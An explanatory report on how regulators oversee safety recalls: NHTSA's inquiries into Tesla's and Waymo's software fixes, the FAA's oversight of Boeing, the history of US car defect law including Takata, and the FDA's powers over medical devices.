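Tesla and Waymo can replace a car's software while it is parked, whereas patients had to visit a clinic to get Abbott's new pacemaker firmware. Tesla's best-known recall covered about two million cars without sending them to a workshop. Such updates inconvenience owners so little that there is seldom much reason to delay them. Checking whether the new software fixed the fault is harder than installing it, and NHTSA has opened inquiries into that question at both companies.

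### How a car recall starts

NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which its staff collect complaints and crash reports and send the manufacturer written questions. If they are still concerned, they move to an engineering analysis, which means studying the crashes more closely and often testing vehicles. The agency normally sends a Recall Request Letter only after the engineering analysis.

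A manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days. The report covers the fault, the number of vehicles, how the company learned of the problem and what it will do about it. The manufacturer must also notify owners and provide a free remedy, except for cars more than 15 years old.

NHTSA can apply a lot of pressure without an order, as it did before Waymo's school bus recall in 2025. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In October of that year, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after news coverage of a Waymo that drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, close to children who were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

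On 24 November, Topka (2025) of NHTSA emailed Waymo (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*) about 19 violations that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. She asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo's internal Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. NHTSA sent its formal questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the next day, and Waymo filed its defect report on 10 December. The recall was legally voluntary, but NHTSA had asked about one eight days before Waymo decided on it.

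### The Autopilot recall of December 2023

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 because Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. The Drive reports 11 of these crashes and describes a years-long fight between Tesla and the agency over how weakly the cars checked that drivers were paying attention.

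The agency moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022 and reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023. It set aside about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or brake for. In another 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automated steering. At least 13 of the crashes the agency linked to foreseeable misuse were fatal.

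Tesla and NHTSA disagreed about what counts as a defect. Autopilot's steering feature, Autosteer, generally worked as Tesla had designed it, and Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. NHTSA thought Autopilot let drivers use it very freely and did too little to keep them engaged, so Tesla could have foreseen that some would stop watching the road. That is a reasonable view of how people behave, and the 211 frontal crashes support it. But the crashes don't show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because drivers without it also hit things they had time to avoid, and NHTSA had no good count of the miles driven with Autopilot on.

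NHTSA began presenting its tentative conclusions to Tesla in October 2023. In the defect report it filed that December, Tesla said it did not agree with the agency's analysis but had decided to issue a recall to resolve the investigation. The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every Tesla on US roads.

Tesla had already made a similar concession over Full Self-Driving, an option that also handles city streets and traffic lights but still needs a driver's supervision. In January 2023 NHTSA asked for a recall because cars using it could, for example, go straight through a junction from a turn-only lane. Tesla disagreed with the agency but recalled 362,758 vehicles the next month. A year earlier it had recalled about 54,000 cars to disable a setting that let them roll slowly through stop signs. That was the easiest kind of software recall to verify, because Tesla only had to remove a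 feature it had added on purpose.

The Autopilot update was harder to assess because it was meant to change how drivers behaved. It made the visual warnings more prominent and made Autosteer easier to switch on and off. It added checks on drivers when they used Autosteer away from motorways or near traffic lights, and it suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. But drivers could still use Autosteer on roads it wasn't designed for, so the update still relied largely on people responding properly to warnings.

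### Crashes after the update

In April 2024 NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall was adequate. Updated cars had crashed, and the agency's preliminary tests of them had raised concerns. Tesla had also stated that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that a driver could readily reverse it. A car could therefore count as repaired in the recall statistics while part of the repair was turned off.

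The following month the agency told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes involving updated cars. The earlier investigation's 467 crashes average roughly seven a month, and 20 crashes in a little under five months is about four a month, so the update may have helped. But the two rates are hard to compare, because crash reports often arrive late, some cars got the update later than others, and the agency may not have counted the two sets of crashes in the same way. A fair test would compare crashes per mile with Autosteer on, before and after the update, and only Tesla had most of the data for that. More than a year after opening the query, NHTSA had not announced whether the remedy was adequate.

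Meanwhile, in October 2024, the agency had opened an inquiry into Full Self-Driving in about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, into 2.88 million cars, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua news agency report carried by Sina Auto. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Tesla released new software the same week. The inquiry was a preliminary evaluation, so any recall request would probably not come soon.

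NHTSA was still taking on new Tesla cases in 2026. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported that the agency began a special investigation in June after a Tesla using an automated driving feature hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. In October, NHTSA was reviewing a petition about speeding in school zones by Tesla's own fleet of about 1,000 robotaxis, but had not yet decided whether to investigate, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026).

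### Waymo's school bus fix

Waymo has more control over its cars than Tesla does because it owns them all. It can update the whole fleet without asking anyone, and no passenger can undo the change. It often updates the software before it files a recall. *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, 2024) reports that Waymo recalled 444 cars in February 2024 after two of them hit the same towed pickup truck, and that it had updated their software the month before.

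The school bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's defect report, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains the fault. Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes register that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

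Waymo installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The fault had appeared only with the August software, so Waymo could perhaps have gone back to the previous release, as Airbus did with the A320. That would have removed any other improvements in the newer release, and Waymo chose to write new code. Airbus's mechanics could confirm their repair by checking a part number because the older software already had a good record. Waymo's fix had no such record, so its presence on every car was little evidence that it worked.

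Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated its software. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, the latest on 12 January. The district again asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when pupils were using the buses, which would have been a modest precaution until the company could show that the fix worked. The NTSB opened its own investigation.

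On 6 November 2026, nearly a year after the fix, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified, in which Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, happened after the company said the remedy was complete, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). Most could fall in this later period even if the rate had dropped sharply, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix and the period afterwards was probably longer. Some may also have had a different cause, which the query is meant to establish.

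Waymo says it has had no citations for school bus incidents since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because police don't see every violation. Waymo itself says the first known incident did not lead to a citation.

Showing that an update has fixed a rare fault takes a lot of driving. Suppose a car wrongly passes one in every 1,000 stopped school buses it meets. After an update, it would have to meet about 3,000 in a row without a mistake before anyone could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. If the rate were still one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 encounters without a mistake would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Waymo's fleet can gather that evidence faster than a single driver could, but to do so it has to meet thousands of school buses with children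 around them.

### Closed freeway lanes

Five of Waymo's recalls since late 2025 each covered most or all of its driverless fleet:

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software, installed before the filing |
| May 2026 | Driving into standing water on faster roads | 3,791 | Tighter weather limits and new maps as an interim measure |
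| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | No freeway driving, then new software |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; no fix yet |
| November 2026 | Mishandling junctions where a person directs traffic | 4,488 | New software, installed before the filing |

In three of the five recalls, Waymo restricted where or when its cars drove because it had no software fix ready. A carmaker that sells its cars would struggle to do this, since it can't easily stop owners from driving on certain kinds of road.

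In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed freeway ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reported that Waymo restricted freeway driving and that its passengers took slower routes through city streets.

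Between 16 and 29 June Waymo installed software that was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on 25 June. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) dates the gradual return to late July, perhaps because passengers came back later than the cars did.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but that three days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Waymo had changed its software twice in five months without solving the problem. It said that none of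 the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another that had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", partly because workers were in the closed lanes. The company can return once it shows regulators that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This condition is sensible after the June fix because it requires evidence of how the cars behave. Sataua does not report a specific test or mileage that would satisfy the department, so Waymo may have trouble predicting when it can return.

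California's decision applied only within the state, but Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

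### Suspending a car that crashes less than people do

Keeping the city service running may have prevented injuries. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. If that is right, taking the cars off the road is itself dangerous, because many passengers would travel with human drivers instead.

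In June 2026 Waymo said its cars had avoided 707 injury crashes, 47 of which would have been serious or fatal, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). Waymo published that count before the end of June, so it covers fewer than 271.3 million miles, which means its cars avoided at least 2.6 injury crashes per million miles. They averaged more than 3 million miles a week in the year to June 2026. As a rough estimate, human drivers covering those miles would have had at least eight more injury crashes a week, including at least one serious crash every two weeks.

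Some independent evidence supports Waymo's claim. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. David Harkey, its president, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer "on a limited scale". The study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reported. In Austin it was higher, but Waymo had driven relatively little there by then, so that result may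 be chance.

The data have weaknesses too. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the researchers had to throw out about a quarter of the crash reports on automated vehicles because they were duplicates, came from private land or didn't describe real crashes. Waymo is also the only large robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can make the same calculation for its rivals. Waymo's own mileage is too small to reveal much about deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so about three deaths would be expected if humans had driven as far as Waymo's cars have.

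The average also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. The school bus fault supports his point, since a single release introduced it after the cars had driven 100 million miles. A good long-term record is a reason to keep most of the service running, but it is much weaker evidence that the current software is safe in the situation that prompted a recall.

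The number of injuries a suspension adds depends heavily on what passengers do instead. Fitzgerald (2026), writing for Streetsblog, cites an estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of public transport users, so a passenger who switches to the bus may be safer. Some people would skip the trip. Others would drive themselves and cover fewer miles than a robotaxi, which also drives empty between fares. Even if Waymo's figures are accurate, a suspension would therefore probably add fewer crashes than it would if human drivers took over all of Waymo's miles.

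The freeway pause should disrupt passengers much less than a full suspension, because many can still take a Waymo by a slower route. It is unclear whether the slower route is safer. City streets have more junctions and pedestrians, but freeway crashes happen at higher speeds. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025 and has since stopped them twice, so its overall record can't show which is safer. A robotaxi that enters a closed lane at speed also endangers road workers, not just the passengers who chose to ride in it.

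## How regulators gained power over manufacturers

California could bar Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 because the company needs a state permit to run driverless cars there. NHTSA could only open inquiries and press for recalls, because nobody needs its permission to sell a new car in the United States. The FAA can keep a new airliner off the market, and the FDA can do the same with a new heart valve. Congress built up the federal agencies' powers over decades, usually after a disaster, and each agency's powers still reflect those disasters.

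### Aircraft need permission

Aviation companies asked to be regulated because, according to the FAA's history of its origins, industry leaders thought aviation couldn't reach its commercial potential until the government made it safer. Congress responded with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which had the Commerce Department license pilots and certify aircraft. Crashes then discredited the department's oversight. One killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach, in 1931, and another killed a US senator in 1935. Congress moved these duties to an independent authority in 1938.

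The present system dates from 1958. Two airliners had collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing all 128 people aboard, and two collisions between civil and military aircraft followed in the spring of 1958, as the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* recounts. That August, Congress passed the Act that created what is now the FAA. The collisions were failures of air traffic control and had little to do with how aircraft were built, but the Act also set out the certificates through which the FAA controls manufacturers.

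The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues three kinds of certificate for aircraft. A type certificate approves a design, a production certificate allows a manufacturer to build copies of it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. The United States Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019) allows the FAA to attach "terms required in the interest of safety" to any of them, so the agency can limit what a manufacturer does without shutting it down. The FAA also controls aircraft already in service through airworthiness directives, which bind airlines as well as manufacturers.

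### Boeing's engineers, working for the FAA

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner itself, and the people who designed a system usually understand it best. For more than 50 years the agency has let some of the manufacturers' own employees do this work on its behalf, as regulators in other countries do. In 2005 it expanded the practice through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company runs a unit of staff who represent the agency. The FAA intended to delegate familiar, low-risk work so that its own engineers could concentrate on whatever was new or critical to safety.

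The FAA delegated far more than that on the 737 MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the agency at first gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA office overseeing Boeing's roughly 1,500 representatives had 45 employees, including 24 engineers.

The committee found good evidence that these representatives couldn't act independently. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure". Some raised problems with the MAX inside Boeing but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In February 2017, 20 months before the first MAX crash, unions representing FAA staff warned the agency that a company with a lot of money at stake would not always judge its own designs correctly. They also thought audits after approval would probably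 miss unsafe features.

FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. The committee concluded that they did so to support Boeing's business interests. More FAA engineers would not have helped much in those two cases, because the engineers had already found the problems.

### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems like MCAS that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must review the assumptions behind a critical design feature, including those about pilots, before it lets the manufacturer approve that feature. It must also approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the FAA's behalf.

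CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes* records that the 2020 Act also repealed a plan for much wider delegation. Since 2013, the FAA had been allowed to certify entire companies to vouch for their own designs and then rely on their assurances.

The FAA approved the MAX 7, the smallest version of the aircraft, in August 2026 after almost a decade, and seems to have applied the reform seriously. FAA (2026) says its staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts, human factors and other critical areas, and required design changes.

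The FAA had already taken another task back from Boeing when it stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025) so that the agency could compare the results. After eight months the FAA had seen "comparable production quality findings" from both, and it let Boeing issue all the certificates from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

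That comparison shows that Boeing's staff were about as strict as the FAA's at the end of the production line, but not that either would catch a hidden fault. The FAA was issuing the certificate for every new MAX in 2023, so its own inspectors must have passed the Alaska Airlines aircraft that left the factory without four door-plug bolts. The agency now wants its inspectors to spend more time on earlier stages of manufacturing, when somebody might have noticed the missing bolts.

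### The production cap

The FAA put stronger pressure on Boeing after a door plug blew out in January 2024. FAA (2024) announced that Boeing could not increase MAX production or open new production lines until the agency was satisfied that the company had fixed its quality problems. The limit was 38 aircraft a month. Insinna, Shepardson and Barrington (2024), in *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers*, called the intervention unprecedented. The FAA probably relied on its power to attach safety terms to a production certificate.

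A cap on future output has a big advantage over a grounding, because aircraft already in service keep flying. Most of the cost falls on the manufacturer, though airlines wait longer for new aircraft and suppliers lose orders. The FAA combined its cap on Boeing's output with close supervision, described in its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). A six-week audit found multiple quality control failures at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan, put more inspectors in the factories, and had senior officials review the company's progress with it every week.

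It is hard to say how much the cap achieved. Fortune (2025) reported that production fell well below the limit in 2024, so the cap didn't constrain Boeing for much of that year. It became more useful to the FAA as Boeing recovered, because the company then had to show good results to grow. Boeing had good reason to want that growth, with a backlog of more than 6,200 commercial aircraft by April 2026, according to AviationPros.

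The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025 and supported a rise to 47 in May 2026, after what Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026) calls a successful "capstone review". Accounts differ on whether a formal cap still exists. AirInsight's *737 MAX* reports that the FAA lifted it in March 2026 and moved to oversight based on Boeing's performance, while other coverage describes only successive increases. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford expected Boeing to ask for more.

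In practice, the FAA still controls how fast Boeing can increase production. Boeing wants to raise 737 production to 52 a month next, according to *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026). For higher rates, it needs a new production line in Everett, Washington. On 23 November, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that the FAA had added the 737 to the Everett factory's production certificate, but that Boeing had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the line or increase its production rate.

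### Cars don't need permission

In 1965 Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety. It opened with the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car that tended to go out of control in turns. GM hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. The scandal helped pass the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads.

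Under the Act, the government sets safety standards and each manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet them. The regulator buys and tests some cars, but it doesn't approve models before they go on sale. This system is inexpensive and lets carmakers release new models quickly. But the regulator usually learns about a dangerous design only after thousands of people have bought the car, so nearly all its power lies in recalls.

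The 1966 Act at first required manufacturers to tell owners about a safety defect but not to pay for the repair. In the early 1970s, GM told owners of Corvairs with heaters that could leak exhaust fumes to pay for the repairs themselves. Congress ended this in 1974 by requiring manufacturers to fix safety defects free of charge. Manufacturers then had much more money at stake in every dispute over whether something was a defect.

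### What counts as a defect

GM fought several of these arguments in court. The 1966 Act defined a defect only loosely, so the federal appeals court in Washington had to work out what the government must prove. It did so mainly in four cases, all called *United States v. General Motors*.

The first case, in 1975, concerned wheels that broke on GM pickup trucks. GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks, often with camper bodies. The court held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation, which includes abuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Failures from ordinary ageing and wear don't count. The government also doesn't have to identify the engineering cause of the failures. NHTSA's case against Tesla's Autopilot also relied on foreseeable misuse.

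Two court decisions in 1977 established that NHTSA doesn't have to wait for deaths before ordering a recall. One involved a steering part that snapped in old Cadillacs, usually at low speed while the driver was parking. GM argued that hardly anyone had been hurt, but the court thought it was common sense that a car that can suddenly lose its steering is unreasonably dangerous, however few injuries it has caused so far. The court reached a similar conclusion in the other case, which involved carburettors that could start engine fires.

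The agency lost the fourth case, in 1988. It had tried to make GM recall 1.1 million of its 1980 X-cars, a family of compact models, because their rear wheels could lock during braking and send the car into a skid. The agency had plenty of complaints from drivers, but all cars skid sometimes, and publicity about the investigation had encouraged people to complain. The government lacked the proof the court wanted, that the X-cars skidded more than comparable cars.

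The X-car decision probably still affects which cases NHTSA is willing to take to court. A wheel that falls off is plainly defective, but a car that brakes badly, or a driver-assistance system that lets drivers get distracted, can be judged defective only by comparison. NHTSA lacked a good count of miles driven with Autopilot on, so it would have had trouble making that comparison if Tesla had refused the 2023 recall.

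### Reports and fines

The next big expansion of regulators' powers followed a scandal over tyres. In 2000 Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres whose treads could peel off at speed. Many were fitted to Ford Explorers, which tended to roll over when this happened. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths in the United States. Two years before the recall, an insurance analyst had emailed the agency about a cluster of failures. Ford had also been replacing the tyres in Saudi Arabia and other countries without telling US regulators.

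Congress passed the TREAD Act within months. It made manufacturers send NHTSA regular data on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and complaints, and report their recalls abroad. It also raised the maximum fine for a related series of violations from less than $1 million to $15 million. Congress raised the maximum to $35 million in 2012. It raised it to $105 million in 2015, after GM had taken a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch linked to 124 deaths.

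Compulsory reports are useful only if companies file them. In 2015 Honda paid $70 million in fines, partly because it had failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over 11 years. NHTSA received data from Honda throughout that period but for most of it didn't notice that claims were missing.

In 2021 NHTSA used its power to demand information in a new way. It ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance, and at first they had to report serious crashes within a day. The agency eased the deadlines and some of the criteria in 2025. The order gave NHTSA crash reports that it would otherwise have had to find in the news. But it didn't require companies to report how many miles they drove, so the agency can count a company's crashes but can't calculate a crash rate from the reports.

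### Takata

The recall of airbags made by the Japanese company Takata is the largest in US history, covering about 67 million inflators. An inflator is a metal canister containing propellant. In a crash, the propellant burns and fills the bag with gas. Takata used ammonium nitrate, which is cheap but breaks down over years of heat and moisture. The damaged propellant can burn too fast, burst the canister and fire metal fragments at the driver. The first confirmed US death was in 2009.

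NHTSA initially had little power over Takata. In November 2014 it asked the company to support a nationwide recall of driver's airbags. Takata refused, arguing that the law made carmakers, not parts suppliers, responsible for recalls. In February 2015 the agency began fining Takata $14,000 a day for failing to cooperate with the investigation. The fines came to little more than $1 million over the next three months, which a company with billions of dollars in annual sales could easily afford.

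Takata was under greater pressure from other sources. Carmakers had begun recalling the airbags themselves, people were still dying, and Congress had held hearings. In May 2015 Takata gave in and declared nearly 34 million inflators defective. In November it signed a consent order, an agreement that a regulator can enforce. It admitted failing to tell NHTSA about the defect in time and agreed to a $200 million penalty, of which it had to pay only $70 million unless it broke the agreement. The agency probably couldn't have demanded much more, because it needed Takata to stay in business and make replacement parts.

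The other terms of the order mattered more than the money:

- Takata could sign no new contracts for ammonium nitrate inflators and had to phase out the ones it was making.
- It had to prove by the end of 2019 that its remaining inflators were safe, or recall them as well.
- An independent monitor would watch the company for five years.

The second condition reversed the burden of proof, which the government had failed to meet in the X-car case. NHTSA no longer had to show that each group of inflators was dangerous, when researchers hadn't fully explained why they burst. At about the same time, Honda, Takata's biggest customer, announced that it would stop using the company's inflators in new cars, which may have hurt Takata more than anything the agency did.

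### Rationing the repairs

There were far too few replacement airbag inflators, so NHTSA set the order of repairs for all the affected carmakers, using its TREAD Act power to speed up a remedy. It divided the country into three zones by heat and humidity and put the oldest cars in the hottest, dampest states first. Its researchers thought inflators along the Gulf of Mexico could become dangerous in less than ten years, while those in the coolest states would take roughly twice as long. When Philips had too few parts for its breathing machines six years later, it began by serving patients in the order they registered. NHTSA's system was much better at getting scarce parts to the people in most danger.

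Some owners received new inflators of the same type, which would also need replacing years later. This was reasonable because a new inflator was safe for several years and the alternative was to leave the old one in place. NHTSA also told most people waiting for a replacement to keep driving with their airbags on, since a recalled airbag was still much more likely to save them than to hurt them.

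NHTSA made an exception for certain 2001 to 2003 Hondas and Acuras. Tests showed that their airbag inflators had up to a 50% chance of bursting in a crash, and in June 2016 the agency urged owners not to drive these cars except to a dealer for repair. Other carmakers later issued "do not drive" warnings for their oldest models, and were still doing so in 2024. These warnings are only advice, whereas airlines must by law follow an airworthiness directive. NHTSA can order a manufacturer to fix a car, but it can't order an owner to bring the car in or stop driving it.

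The repairs went slowly as a result. At the end of 2018, three years after the consent order, about 16.7 million of the 50 million inflators then under recall had not been replaced. Carmakers sent letters and text messages and paid people to knock on doors. Many of the cars were old and had been resold several times, and their owners were often hard to find or had little time to spend at a dealer. By 2025 NHTSA had confirmed 28 deaths from the inflators in the United States and at least 400 injuries.

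Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 for giving carmakers false test data and agreed to pay $1 billion, mostly to the carmakers. It went bankrupt a few months later. The carmakers continued the repairs because the law made them responsible for their cars regardless of who had made the part. If Congress had put the duty on suppliers alone, the recall could have failed when Takata went bankrupt.

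### Medical devices

The FDA had almost no control over new medical devices until 1976. A 1938 law let it go to court against devices that were dangerous or falsely labelled, but manufacturers didn't have to show that a device was safe before selling it. Drugs did need advance review, and the lack of it for devices had terrible consequences.

The Dalkon Shield was a contraceptive device that doctors placed in the womb. A.H. Robins began selling it nationally in 1971, and more than two million American women used it. Its tail string was a bundle of fine fibres inside a sheath, and bacteria could travel up between the fibres. Women suffered severe infections, infertility and dangerous miscarriages, and about 20 died. In June 1974 the FDA asked Robins to stop selling the device, and the company did. But many women who already had the device kept it for years, because Robins didn't advise doctors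 to remove it from all users until 1980 and didn't offer to pay for removal until 1984.

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave the FDA power to review medical devices before they go on sale. Manufacturers must show that the riskiest devices are safe and effective. For a moderate-risk device, they usually need only show that it is much like one already on the market. The law also let the agency order notifications, repairs and refunds, and required regular inspections of factories that make the riskier devices.

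Congress added more powers in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. Auditors had estimated that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the FDA, so the Act required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. Congress was also responding to fractures of the Björk-Shiley heart valve in hundreds of patients. Doctors had struggled to find everyone who had one, so manufacturers of certain critical devices now have to keep track of patients. The Act also gave the FDA its power to order recalls, which it has hardly ever used.

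Consent decrees have been more useful in practice. After repeated bad inspections, the FDA can ask the Justice Department to take a company to court, and most companies settle by agreeing to a decree. In 1999 Abbott agreed to pay $100 million and stop selling many of its diagnostic test kits until it had fixed its factories. The FDA let it keep selling kits that hospitals couldn't do without. The Philips decree of 2024 is similar. A decree has more force than a single fine because it lasts for years, a judge can punish violations, and the company's sales depend on satisfying the regulator.

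### The levers

The three agencies ended up with many of the same levers, though some are much stronger than others:

| Lever | FAA | NHTSA | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | Certificates for the design, the factory and each aircraft | None | Advance review of most riskier devices |
| Knowledge of where each unit is | Aircraft register and maintenance records | State registration records, often out of date for old cars | Good for some implants, poor for many devices used at home |
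| Compulsory incident reports | From manufacturers and airlines | From manufacturers, and from operators of automated cars | From manufacturers and hospitals |
| Inspectors on site | At Boeing and its suppliers | Rarely; it mainly tests cars it has bought | Regular factory inspections |
| Penalties | Small next to Boeing's income | Up to $105 million, adjusted for inflation | Fines, prosecution and court decrees |
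| Control of future output | Limits on production | Only by agreement, as with Takata | Court decrees that stop production |

Fines are usually the weakest of these powers, though they get the most publicity. In 2015 Boeing settled 13 FAA investigations for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure compared this with Boeing's gross profit of more than $80 billion over roughly the period of the violations. The initial payment was about 0.015% of that profit. Gross profit is calculated before many costs are deducted, so the comparison makes the fine look a little smaller than it was, but a fine ten times as large would still have been trivial. The FAA hadn't collected the extra $24 million by mid-2019, although The Washington Post reported that Boeing had missed some of its obligations.

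Control of future output costs a large manufacturer much more, and a regulator can relax that control step by step as the company improves. It works best on a company with unfilled orders. It would have little effect on a company leaving the market anyway, or on a product that is no longer made.

Knowing where each unit is matters most once a product is in use, because an agency with the power to order a repair may still be unable to reach the people who need it. Airlines could quickly trace every affected A320, but Philips and the carmakers that had used Takata's airbags struggled to find many of their customers.

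### What makes them weaker

Regulators depend on manufacturers to explain their own products. NHTSA staff looked at GM's ignition switch in 2007 and again in 2010 and decided not to open an investigation. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving and cut power to the airbags, but the staff didn't understand the connection. GM's engineers were also slow to work it out, and the company didn't share everything it knew. Delegating difficult technical work makes this dependence worse, because the agency gradually loses the people who can check it.

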